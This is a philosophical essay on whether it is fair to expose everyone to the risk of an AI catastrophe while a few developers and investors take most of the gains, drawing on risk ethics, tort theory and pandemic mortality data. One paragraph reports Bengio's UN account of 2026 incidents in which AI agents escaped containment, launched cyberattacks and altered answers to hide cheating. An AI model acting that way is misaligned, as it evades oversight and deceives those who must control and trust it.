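# When Everyone Bears the Risk of an AI Catastrophe and a Few Take Most of the Gains

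## The problem and the ideas needed to judge it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make some people very rich, but several of the people who build it think it could also cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or ruins a large part of humanity. The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy about when, and on what terms, one person may expose others to a chance of harm. Its usual cases are small, such as a factory that puts its neighbours at risk. AI is a harder case because the risk falls on everyone alive, while most of the profit would go to developers, their investors and a few rich countries.

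In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask readers to think of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody somewhere creates superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities, she will share the risk of destruction, even though she has no part in the project and nobody has asked for her consent. They think it plausible that this risk would be more than very small, and the worst outcomes include human extinction. They conclude that fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well.

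This claim is more qualified than it looks. The paper assumes, without arguing, that superintelligence is coming. It also does not defend a theory of fairness. It asks how the prospect of superintelligence should shift the priorities of people who already hold different values, so the conclusion about the girl applies only to those who give fairness some weight. Bostrom and colleagues later generalise the point into a "Risk Compensation Principle", but they say little about why an equal share of the danger would not be fair enough by itself, so someone could accept everything they say about the girl's risk and draw the opposite conclusion.

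### The argument from equal exposure

The opposite moral runs like this:

1. Everyone is equally exposed to an AI catastrophe.
2. If everyone is equally exposed to a risk, imposing it is fair.
3. So imposing the risk of an AI catastrophe is fair.

This point has some merit. When residents complain about a waste plant beside a poor district, they object largely because they breathe the fumes while the owners live upwind. But extinction would kill everyone, including the girl, the chief executive of an AI company and his children, so it is hard to accuse him of pushing a danger onto others that he would not bear himself.

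The argument is also valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. An objector has to deny either that people are equally exposed or that equal exposure is enough. The second objection is more interesting, and it rests on the fact that the gains are unequal. Suppose a man stakes his own life and his neighbour's on a single spin of the same revolver, and collects a large prize if they both live. She ran exactly the same risk as he did, but it would be odd to offer her that as a complete answer if she objected.

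The neighbour in the revolver case has two separate complaints. She never agreed to play, and he keeps the whole prize. Giving her half would resolve only the second complaint. The girl in Azerbaijan has both complaints too, and the argument from equal exposure answers neither of them.

A defender of the argument can still reply that the distribution of risk and the distribution of wealth are separate matters with separate rules. On this view, if the gains are badly divided, the fault lies in how they were divided, not in how the risk was imposed. Much depends on whether the two matters really are separate, and the disagreement is hard to state without a few terms.

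### Exposure, prospects and baselines

Let *p* be the probability of an event that could cause a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or terrorists using one to make a pathogen. A person's *exposure* is the probability that she comes to harm if this happens. Her overall chance of harm is *p* multiplied by her exposure. If *p* were 2% and her exposure were 50%, she would face a 1% chance of harm. Extinction kills everyone, so everyone's exposure to it is 1 and premise 1 is true by definition. In any milder catastrophe some people survive, and exposures can differ.

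A *prospect* consists of all the outcomes a person may face, good and bad, each with its probability. In the extinction case, the girl faces death with probability *p* and, with probability 1 − *p*, a life that AI has perhaps made a little easier. An early investor in a successful AI company faces the same probability of death but, with probability 1 − *p*, gets a fortune. Their exposures are identical, but their prospects are very different. This is the challenge to the argument from equal exposure in its simplest form.

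Whether a prospect is good or bad depends on the alternative it is compared with, called the *baseline*. The baseline could be a world in which nobody builds the technology or one in which somebody builds it later and more carefully, and the choice between them matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might lead to medicine that stops ageing from limiting human lifespan, so people who care a great deal about their own survival may want it to arrive in time to save them. Compared with a world in which superintelligence comes thirty years later, fast development offers an old man a chance at that medicine that he would otherwise miss. The girl could wait the thirty years, so for her speed brings extra danger with much less in return, at least if people use the delay well.

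One can judge an arrangement *ex ante*, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by what they end up with. The two judgments can differ sharply, as Bostrom and colleagues show with a thought experiment in a note about how AI might reshuffle wealth. Everyone's name goes into an urn, and each person draws one, gives up her own possessions and takes those of the person named. Before the draw, everyone has the same prospects, since a pauper is as likely as a billionaire to end up with the billion. Afterwards there are as many paupers and billionaires as before, so inequality ex post is unchanged. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor changed places with the rich.

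### Diamond's coin

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond gave the classic reason to care about equality ex ante even though it can leave the world as unequal as it was. He was commenting on the work of John Harsanyi, who had argued that a society should choose between risky options by expected utility, as a rational individual does, and that it then has to rank them by adding up the welfare of its members. In Diamond's counterexample, two people, A and B, have equal need for and equal claims to a good that can't be divided, such as the last dose of a medicine.

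| | Heads | Tails | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | A gets it | A gets it | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | A gets it | B gets it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Since A and B have equal claims, giving the medicine to A is exactly as good as giving it to B. One of the axioms behind Harsanyi's result implies that a lottery between two equally good options is just as good as either, so tossing a coin is no better than giving the medicine to A. Diamond thought this plainly wrong, because the coin toss gives B a fair chance and giving the medicine to A does not. He concluded that the axiom may be reasonable for one person's choices but should not govern a society's choices among several people.

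If Diamond is right, the coin toss must be fair because of the chances it gives each person, since either way one person ends up with the medicine and the other with none, just as when A gets it outright. *Ex ante egalitarianism* generalises this idea and holds that fairness requires equal prospects before the outcome is known.

Ex ante egalitarianism requires equal *prospects*. In Diamond's example only the medicine is at stake, so A and B have equal prospects if they have the same chance of getting it. The view therefore seems to support the argument from equal exposure, since everyone has the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. But AI also puts a great deal of wealth at stake, and people with the same chance of dying can have different chances of becoming rich. An ex ante egalitarian who counts both the risk and the wealth has to say that the girl and the investor are in unequal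 positions. She can support premise 2 only if she has some reason to ignore the gains.

The coin example has two limits that matter for what follows. First, the coin toss seems fair largely because Diamond made the good indivisible. If there had been two doses, nobody would have praised a toss that gave both to the winner. The danger of extinction is like the single dose, since nobody can spare the girl from it while the project goes ahead. But money can be divided, like the two doses, and a good part of what AI may bring is money or things that money buys. Second, equality of prospects only compares people with one another and doesn't guarantee any of them a minimum. Pouring the medicine down the sink also gives A and B equal chances. Similarly, a monstrous project that gave everyone a 50% chance of death and the same small reward would satisfy an ex ante egalitarian who cared about nothing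 else.

### Does the risk really fall on everyone?

The girl in Azerbaijan was a philosopher's example, set in a future that her inventors described as speculative. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were describing the danger to governments in similar terms. On 23 September the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said there that AI, "if managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (KSL, *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*).

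The third witness, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, did not run an AI company. He co-chairs the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the threat crosses borders and that no member of the Council can contain it alone. He added that a small group in a handful of countries is making the decisions about it, which is the girl's first complaint, about consent, applied to nearly everyone.

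Warnings from Amodei and Altman deserve some skepticism, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but he pointed to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide that they had cheated. He said many independent experts had validated these incidents. They are good evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but much weaker evidence about how far a catastrophe would spread, since no catastrophe has happened.

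The speakers' 2026 testimony, taken at face value, supports the claim that everyone is exposed to the risk. Premise 1 also requires that everyone be *equally* exposed, which calls for a different kind of evidence. A danger to humanity as a whole reaches everyone, but not necessarily to the same degree, just as a pandemic can enter every country and kill at a different rate in each. Bostrom and colleagues likewise say that the girl bears "her share" of the risk, but they do not say how large that share is.

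### A risk of unknown size

People disagree far more about how large *p* is than about whom the risk affects, and some think *p* is negligible. US President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*, though he also told the UN that the technology needs watching. His science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control are no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global governance, according to KSL. Bengio called the dangers real and imminent but conceded in the same speech that the future is uncertain and debated.

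Altman argued, in Stanciuc's paraphrase, that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or at 0.1%. If he meant this literally, the inquiry could stop here, because no share of the profits would make any *p* above zero fair to the girl. But he offered the Council a looser working rule, that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. A strong case can be mistaken, so some risk remains under this rule, and so does the question of who gets what in exchange for bearing it.

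The two figures he mentioned differ by a factor of a hundred, and the speeches give no basis for choosing between them, so it is better to leave *p* as a variable. Some questions about fairness do not depend on *p*. If the girl and the investor are equally exposed at 10%, they are equally exposed at 0.1%, and he stands to gain more in both cases. Other questions depend on it heavily, such as whether the girl ends up better off than under the baseline. A modest improvement in her life might be enough if *p* is small, but no improvement would be enough if *p* is sufficiently large. For these questions the useful answer is a threshold value of *p*, which readers can compare with their own estimates of the danger.

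The judgment has to be made in a certain order. The first step is to decide whether fairness is measured over the danger alone or over the danger together with its benefits, because this determines whether the gains are relevant. The second is to establish whether people are equally exposed, who gains from AI, and by how much. These facts together give a prospect for each group, and a numerical example with three people will make the prospects easier to compare. Rival tests of fairness can then be applied to those prospects, and they do not all agree. The last step is to ask what developers and governments owe to someone in the girl's position, and whether any current scheme would get it to her.

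## Whether to judge the risk alone or the risk together with its benefits

The argument from equal exposure assumes that the gains from AI are irrelevant. A person's *risk share* is her exposure considered alone. Her *package* is everything, good and bad, that an activity or a system of activities brings her. On the *risk-only view*, risk to life should be distributed fairly in its own right, so equal risk shares are fair whatever people gain elsewhere. On the *package view*, fairness depends on how people's packages compare.

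### Reasons for judging the risk alone

Many people hate to see a price put on life. In 1973 someone at General Motors calculated in an internal memo that fires after collisions cost the company $2.40 per car, based on about 500 deaths a year, $200,000 per life and 41 million cars. Geistfeld (2018) recounts that the memo infuriated a jury and that the company faced damages of $1.2 billion even after a reduction. He thinks this resistance plausibly comes from a principle that safety matters more than money, though he grants that nobody wants to spend everything on safety.

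The legal scholar Gregory Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, defends a principle of this kind. He thinks it is a mistake to treat harm as one more cost with an optimal level, because harm impairs a person's basic powers of agency. Death is the extreme case because nobody can repair it. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* traces a good deal of American safety regulation to this fact, since regulators sometimes demand more precaution against irreparable injuries than a comparison of costs would justify. If that is right, a cheque for the girl seems the wrong kind of thing to weigh against her death.

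Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) suggests a more general reason. Walzer argued that different goods have different social meanings and so should be distributed by different rules. Medical care should go to the sick and public office to the qualified, and money should buy neither. One of his examples is the American conscription law of 1863, which let a man escape the draft for $300. People who put up with great inequality in houses and clothes could still object that the rich were buying their way out of the danger of battle. Walzer did not make risk to life a sphere of its own, but his argument extends easily to it.

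Safety regulators also often set the same limit on every individual's probability of death, whoever profits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that the most common proposals for the level below which a risk of death is of little concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A uniform limit protects a poor family as well as a rich one, and the poor family can't be persuaded to waive it for money.

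These are good reasons to treat risk to life with special care, but they don't establish premise 2. It is hard to say how much money would make up for a given chance of death, but we can compare the girl with the investor without knowing this, because they bear the same share of the risk and he gets far more. Similarly, a soldier can object to being paid less than another on the same patrol without putting a monetary value on his life. Some of what AI may bring is also not money. Medicine that slows ageing would compensate people for a risk to life with extra years of life, so the benefit and the possible harm would be of nearly the same kind.

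Walzer's principle may even count against the developers. He worried that people with a great deal of one good can use it to command all the others. A company that spends its capital on something that might kill everyone is turning money into power over strangers' lives. The safety limits cap how much risk a person may face, and a risk above the cap does not become fair just because everybody faces it. If *p* were 1%, each person's chance of dying in an extinction would be a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 that Hansson gives as roughly the top of the range.

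Someone can believe that safety has special importance and still take benefits into account. Keating, who refuses to treat harm as just another cost, says in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000) that fairness in accident law is largely about apportioning both the burdens and the benefits of risky activities.

### What equal chances of death leave out

There is a technical literature on how fairly a danger is spread, which began with Ralph Keeney's papers of 1980. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, give a version general enough to cover extinction. They consider a population of *n* people and assign a probability to every group that might die together, from nobody to everybody. These probabilities fix three quantities:

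- α(*i*), the probability that person *i* dies;
- β(*k*), the probability that exactly *k* people die;
- M(*k*, *i*), the probability that person *i* dies along with exactly *k* − 1 others.

Keeney, Sarin and others built their measures from α and β. Gajdos and colleagues add M because they think the number of people who share one's fate can matter. For instance, soldiers may prefer to patrol together even if each would face the same chance of death patrolling separately.

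Extinction has probability *p*, and otherwise nobody dies. So α(*i*) and M(*n*, *i*) both equal *p* for every person, and all the other entries of M are zero. These figures show no inequality between persons. Only β could indicate a problem, since it gives probability *p* to the death of all *n* people, and people can disagree about how bad that is. Gajdos and colleagues imagine four passengers on a sinking ship whose lifeboat is built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, or let all four board and accept a 50% chance that the boat sinks. Each passenger has a 50% chance of death either way. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes will prefer drawing lots, but someone who thinks it fairer for everyone to share the same fate will prefer letting all four board.

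If one of the four stood to inherit a fortune on reaching land, no entry in α, β or M would change. Gajdos and colleagues restrict themselves to societies in which people's exposure to risk is the only relevant difference between them, and they mention other work that treats risks and benefits together. A perfect equality score on these measures is therefore good evidence that people have equal risk shares, but concluding from it that building AI is fair assumes premise 2.

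The passengers also differ from the girl in that their ship is already sinking. The skipper can therefore only choose how to spread an existing danger, whereas a developer creates the danger.

Equal chances also matter less in an extinction than in Diamond's coin toss. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, distinguishes correlated risks, where everyone dies or nobody does, from anti-correlated ones, where some people die and others don't. If a contaminated food is certain to kill exactly one of three people, two survive because the third dies, and it matters that each had the same chance of dying. Extinction is a perfectly correlated risk, so nobody survives because someone else dies, and equal chances of death settle no conflict between people. The conflict is over whether to take the risk at all, and people's views on that will depend on what they stand to gain.

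Bovens's method also helps locate the inequality once we include the gains. In the table below, 0 is the welfare of someone killed in an extinction, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Extinction (probability *p*) | Survival (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Investor | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − *p*) |

Bovens values an unequal outcome by finding the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it. For someone moderately averse to inequality, this level is the square of the average of the square roots of people's welfare. In the survival column it is ((√1 + √4)/2)² = 2.25, which is a tenth below the average welfare of 2.5 because of the inequality. The investor's expected welfare is also four times the girl's for every *p* below 1. Everyone fares equally in the extinction column, so anyone who studies only that column will miss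 the inequality.

Philosophers of climate change have had a similar dispute about rights to emit greenhouse gases. In *Just Emissions* (2012), Simon Caney called a theory *isolationist* if it applies a separate principle to emission rights, such as equal shares per head, and *integrationist* if it treats them together with people's claims to everything else. He favoured integrationism. People value emissions only as a means to things such as heating and transport, which someone with solar panels can have while emitting less, so there is little reason to insist on equal emissions among people whose other resources differ enormously.

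Emissions are an imperfect parallel for risk because a person can find a substitute for an emissions permit but not for her life. This makes isolationism more attractive for risk than for emissions. I think it justifies strict limits on how much risk anyone may face, whatever the benefits, but it doesn't show that the benefits stop mattering once the risks are equal.

### Hansson's equitable system

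Hansson has given one of the fullest defences of the package view. He starts by attacking a rule that most risk analysts accept, which is that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. His example, from the talk *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson 2000), is a polluting industry in Sweden. The economic gains to the whole population may exceed the total harm to health, but the neighbours bear all the pollution and get a much smaller share of the gains. Under the rule, the industry is still acceptable, because one person's benefit can make up for another's danger.

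Risk analysts let one person's gain outweigh another's loss, but Hansson points out that economists usually don't allow this with money, because their standard is Pareto optimality. He thinks the combination of the two rules is especially hard on the poor. The economists' standard protects a rich man who objects to giving a poor woman money, but the risk analysts' rule can allow him to expose her to a danger despite her objection, provided that he profits enough.

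Hansson also describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. This case shows that the expected number of deaths isn't all that matters, but it doesn't support judging the risk together with its benefits, since the repairman's complaint is about his share of the risk. The polluting industry is the better example, because there the neighbours can also complain about who gets the money.

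Hansson starts from a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risks by other people, rather than from the totals. Such a right holds unless something overrides it. An absolute right would rule out driving. Hansson doesn't think that permitting risks below a certain probability can solve the problem. He borrows Robert Nozick's argument that a tradition on which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no threshold for trivial harms, and so no obvious place to set one for small probabilities. Requiring everyone's actual consent wouldn't work either, because any resident of a town could stop everyone else from driving.

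So Hansson looks for a condition that would override the right, and tries five in turn:

1. A greater benefit, to anybody at all, outweighs the risk.
2. A greater benefit to the exposed person herself outweighs it.
3. Either condition 2 holds, or the risk is part of a system in which several people face the same risk, and her benefits from the system outweigh it.
4. The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.
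5. The risk is part of an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Condition 1 restates the analysts' rule. Condition 2 would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's drive through Stockholm doesn't benefit the people it might endanger. Condition 3 lets drivers accept danger from one another in return for being allowed to drive, but only when the risks and benefits they exchange are of the same kind. Hansson imagines a woman who lives near a factory whose product she never uses, but who uses the product of a distant factory that endangers other people. Condition 4 allows this indirect exchange. It also allows a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds, in condition 5, that each person must get a fair share of the advantages.

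The argument from equal exposure closely resembles condition 3. Everyone does face the same risk of extinction, as the condition requires, but the argument omits the other requirement, that the girl's own benefits outweigh her risk. Condition 5 is stricter still, because developers would have to justify exposing *her*. Showing that AI is good for humanity on the whole, or that she gains a little from it, would not be enough.

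Hansson calls this proposal preliminary, and it leaves open what makes a system equitable. Steigleder complains in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only philosophical sketches, which seems right. But condition 5 counts against premise 2 even if it is incomplete, because a fair system must do more than spread the danger evenly.

Charles Fried's *An Anatomy of Values* (1970) offers a related idea, describing the exchange of risks as a common pool. People accept some danger from others and in return may impose some, in proportion to the seriousness of their purposes. A father rushing a sick child to hospital may draw more from the pool than a teenager racing for fun. The girl in Azerbaijan has put her life into the pool like everybody else and has taken very little out, whereas an AI company would be taking out an enormous amount.

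Madeleine Hayenhjelm's account has two steps. Society first asks whether a risky activity is justified, given how large the risk is and how it is spread. If some groups then face a higher risk than others, society tries to correct this through consent, precaution and compensation. The second step doesn't apply to an extinction risk, because no group faces a higher risk than another. Any unfairness in the girl's position would therefore have to be considered at the first step.

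The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, doubts that critics of cost-benefit reasoning have an alternative to it. She accuses them of confusing the question of which risks to permit with the question of who should bear the costs. She thinks that when they do say which risks are permissible, they still add up gains and losses across people. Her distinction supports the reply that any unfairness in who gains from AI is a separate matter, which people can settle later.

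This works reasonably well for car accidents, because there is usually somebody left to pay and somebody to be paid, but after an extinction there would be neither. Whatever the girl gets for running the risk has to reach her while she is alive, so it is part of her prospect from the start. If the division of the gains is left until later, she takes on the danger now with only a promise in return.

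I don't think the charge that it covertly adds up benefits and risks across people applies to condition 5, which compares each person's benefits with her own risks. But the condition is very demanding. Among eight billion people, somebody will surely lose on balance from any large technology, and it seems absurd that one such person could forbid it. In his talk, Hansson allows for "exceptional cases" but says little about what they are.

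### Exposure and imposition

Even if only the risk matters, Premise 2 is doubtful, because facing a risk differs from imposing it. In his classic article *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), George Fletcher argued that victims have a right to compensation for injuries that result from *nonreciprocal* risks, which are greater in degree and different in order from any that the victim imposed in return. Two pilots flying near each other impose roughly equal risks, so neither owes the other compensation for a mid-air collision unless one of them was negligent. A pilot who crashes into a house does owe the owner compensation, because houses pose no danger to planes.

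But the pilot is in the plane too, and is at least as likely to die in the crash as anyone below him. On Fletcher's principle, this doesn't reduce what he owes, because what matters is what each party does to the other.

The AI developer is like the pilot, and the girl is like the person on the ground. If AI escapes control, the developer may die with everyone else, so he and the girl face the same risk, but she has imposed none on him. Rival developers are more like the two pilots. An executive at one company can't complain much about the danger from another while he creates the same sort of danger, but the girl can complain about both companies.

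Fletcher deliberately ignores an activity's social benefits when he asks whether a victim has a right to recover. His position is therefore close to the risk-only view, but it doesn't support the argument from equal exposure. His principle is about compensation, though, and a nonreciprocal risk may still be permissible. In a 1910 case he discusses, a captain kept his ship tied to somebody else's dock during a storm. The court agreed that this was reasonable but still made the defendant pay for the $500 of damage. So Fletcher's principle doesn't rule out building AI, though it does mean that developers who impose the risk can't count their own exposure as compensation.

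Adam Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle because he finds no compelling moral rationale for it. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Using these considerations instead makes little difference for AI. The girl can't avoid the risk and gets little of the benefit. The developers could avoid the risk by acting together, whereas villagers in Azerbaijan couldn't, however many of them tried. A single company could argue, with some justification, that it can't avoid the risk alone because its rivals would go ahead without it.

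### How wide the package should be

Condition 5 refers to a "system" of risk-taking, and a good deal depends on how large the system is. Suppose somebody could estimate what the girl stands to lose and gain in units of welfare, and came up with these invented figures:

| What the package includes | Expected loss | Expected benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new AI model | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| All advanced AI | 10 | 12 | +2 |
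| All of social life | 40 | 200 | +160 |

Taken alone, the new model is bad for her, but it is part of a larger activity that is slightly good for her and a society that is very good for her. Conversely, a model that designs a malaria vaccine might be acceptable on its own even if advanced AI as a whole were not. Hansson mentions a milder version of the problem in workplace safety, where the priority given to radiation protection may depend on whether officials group it with other radiation issues or with other hazards at work.

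Weighing the risks and benefits of each model separately is too narrow. Suppose developers release a thousand models, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Each is well under the 1 in 10,000 limit, but the chance that at least one causes extinction is about 1%. Benefits are also hard to assign to single models, since each model builds on earlier ones and several may contribute to the same drug.

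A package containing all of social life is too wide, because almost any risk would pass. The girl is far better off with vaccines and electricity than she would be alone in a forest, so a company could add a large new danger and still leave her better off overall. The two-class society had the same problem, since its lower class did slightly better than it would outside society. Extinction also differs from the ordinary dangers in such a package because it would take away the benefits too, including the vaccines and electricity. Hansson notes that over many decisions, good luck in some places tends to offset bad luck in others, but he thinks it cannot offset effects as extreme as a nuclear war.

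I suggest including a benefit only if the girl would lose it without the risky activity. She would still have her vaccines if nobody built superintelligence, so they don't help justify building it. The same goes for a phone app that spots crop disease using a small, harmless model. The package then contains all AI advanced enough to contribute to a catastrophe, along with the benefits that depend on it.

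Hansson's example of the two factories is a problem for this suggestion. The woman's favourite product would still exist if the factory beside her house closed, so by my test the product can't justify the fumes, and the test rules out his indirect exchange. I still think the exchange is fair, because both factories operate under one general permission and the people near each of them gain from it. If a town withdrew the permission, she would lose her product too. A general permission to build advanced AI does much less for the girl. She is not going to build any, and most of the benefits she might get from other people's AI are already in the package.

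### The risks of ordinary life

An obvious objection is that AI should be judged no differently from the many ordinary activities that create shared risks and private gains. Waisman, in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, observes that people impose nontrivial risks of death on others when they build skyscrapers, manufacture prescription drugs or operate power plants. The owners of these businesses often get rich, but few people think their profits alone make the risks unfair.

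Part of this objection is right. The package view does not require everyone to gain equally from every activity, and an airline owner's wealth is no reason to ground his planes. But his passengers get to travel, and people on the ground can also fly or earn a living from trade that depends on flying. Many of them also impose risks on others by driving cars and heating their homes. Fletcher calls such dangers the background risks of group living, and thinks people should accept them without compensation when everyone contributes about equally to them.

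Where people don't contribute equally, the law often steps in. Keating points out in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* that judges regularly appeal to fairness when they make businesses pay for the accidents they cause. A family living under a flight path therefore has a claim against the airline if it is hit, and that claim is part of its package. Extinction would wipe out the girl's claim along with everyone who could pay it, so the everyday comparison leaves out the right to compensation that makes everyday risks easier to accept.

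The objector could still find ordinary businesses that fail condition 5. A chemical plant might enrich its owners while exposing its neighbours to fumes and giving them no jobs, useful products or compensation. I don't think that counts against the condition, because a plant like that is unfair to its neighbours even if such plants are common.

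## Whether people are in fact equally exposed

Premise 1, that everyone is equally exposed, is true of extinction by definition, but people also fear AI catastrophes that would leave survivors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, classes a risk as catastrophic if it affects about 10% or more of the world's people but civilisation can recover. At the 10% threshold, nine in ten people escape, and premise 1 is true only if the girl in Azerbaijan is as likely to escape as the investor.

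A high death toll doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a catastrophe kills a fraction *f* of humanity, and a well-protected group makes up a fraction *s* of it. Even if everyone outside the group dies first, the group's average exposure must be at least

(*f* − (1 − *s*)) / *s*,

or zero if that number is negative. Let the group be the richest tenth of humanity, so that *s* = 0.1. If 90% of people die, the formula gives zero, so all the rich could in principle live. If 99% die, it gives 0.9, and most of the rich must die too. No real disaster would sort people so neatly, but the arithmetic shows that a death toll forces equality only when almost nobody is left.

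Even extinction might not be perfectly equal, since it could take months and a man with a bunker would live longer than most people. If he is old, he would also lose fewer years of life than the girl, though this changes how much he has at stake rather than his chance of dying. Neither point weakens premise 1 much.

### Beck's smog

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck gave the best-known defence of something like premise 1. In *Risk Society* (1986) he argued that conflict in industrial countries had mainly been about who gets wealth, and was coming to be about who bears the hazards that industry produces, such as radiation and polluted air. He thought these hazards would level social differences, writing that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He also described a boomerang effect, in which hazards sooner or later reach the people who profit from them.

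Beck's slogan oversimplifies his view. He conceded in the same book that many risks are concentrated among the poor and that wealthy people can buy safety, but he claimed that buying safety works less well as hazards grow. For example, a rich family can drink bottled water but has to breathe the same air as everyone else.

Beck's critics think wealth still strongly affects how exposed people are. Dean Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, argued that Beck could dismiss class only because he thought of risk as a single undifferentiated catastrophe. Curran thought that if harm comes in degrees, relative wealth matters *more* as hazards multiply, because the rich use it to reach the safer places and everyone else is left with the rest. This seems right even about smog, because people with money can buy air filters or move upwind.

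Beck and Curran disagree less about AI than one might expect. Extinction would affect rich and poor alike, as Beck thought smog did. Curran's argument applies to milder catastrophes, though how much wealth would protect people depends on the catastrophe.

### An engineered pandemic

AI could help someone design or produce a pathogen, and COVID-19 offers recent evidence about who would die if it caused a pandemic. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths.

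Poorer people were in more danger from the start, because they were more likely to catch Covid-19. *Breaking the inequality-pandemic cycle* (2025), which the UN's HIV/AIDS programme (UNAIDS) published for a council of economists, doctors and politicians, cites antibody surveys from Brazil in mid-2020. The surveys found that people in the poorest fifth were more than twice as likely to have had the virus as people in the richest fifth. Indigenous people were nearly five times as likely to test positive as white people.

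Spare rooms, savings and jobs they could do from home gave the rich much of their protection during the pandemic, whereas in crowded suburbs of Harare staying indoors could mean going hungry. In Sweden, the risk of ending up in intensive care rose as income fell, and the pattern remained after adjusting for vaccination. An opinion piece about the UNAIDS report in Daily Maverick (2025), a South African newspaper, accused the wealthy of acting to "pass their pandemic risk off to others".

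Wealth also seems to have protected whole countries, and more so as the pandemic went on. *Mortality in Four Waves of COVID-19 Is Differently Associated with Healthcare Capacities* compares mortality rates in the second and third waves with those in the first:

| Countries and regions by income | Wave 2, as a share of wave 1 | Wave 3, as a share of wave 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29% | 28% |
| Upper-middle | 76% | 79% |
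| Lower-middle | 88% | 90% |
| Low | 135% | 135% |

These comparisons are uncertain because many poor countries record deaths badly. WHO received information about the cause of only about a third of the estimated 61 million deaths worldwide in 2023. But only a very large error could account for the whole difference between a fall of more than 70% in rich countries and a rise of 35% in poor ones.

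Poverty did not always mean more danger, though, because COVID-19 mostly killed the old. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) estimated that in New York City in spring 2020 the virus killed 0.06% of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% of those over 75. Poor countries tend to have young populations, so *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) forecast from age, sex and existing illness that the virus would kill 0.11% of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of the Asia-Pacific. The paper warned that its figures for poorer regions were lower bounds, because they were based on data from places with advanced hospitals. The Americas suffered the largest setback in life expectancy, according to WHO, and many higher-income countries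 had not fully recovered by 2023.

Some evidence supports Beck's boomerang. UNAIDS reports a regression across 151 countries in which excess mortality was higher where incomes were more unequal, after controlling for national income and health spending. If inequality makes it harder for a country to control an outbreak, some of the extra danger may reach the rich too. UNAIDS stresses that this association does not prove causation, and the result was not statistically significant for African countries alone.

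An engineered pathogen might kill people of all ages. Poor countries would then lose the one large advantage that their young populations gave them in 2020, and their hospitals would still be weaker. The girl's village might be lucky, since a virus could take weeks to reach a place with few visitors. But the investor can take a doctor and move somewhere just as remote.

### Power cuts and hunger

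A cyberattack on electricity or payments could hit rich countries hardest at first, because they depend most on computers. A family with a well and a vegetable plot can manage without online banking for longer than a family in a Manhattan high-rise. Poorer countries' advantage would probably not last, because rich countries have more generators, fuel reserves and engineers, and would presumably repair their own networks first.

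Hurricane Maria, which destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid in 2017, shows that people can die when repairs are slow. The government first counted 64 deaths. In *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* (2018), researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 deaths over about five months and found that the raised risk of death lasted longest in the poorest municipalities. A hurricane also wrecks roads and houses, so power cuts don't account for all of these deaths.

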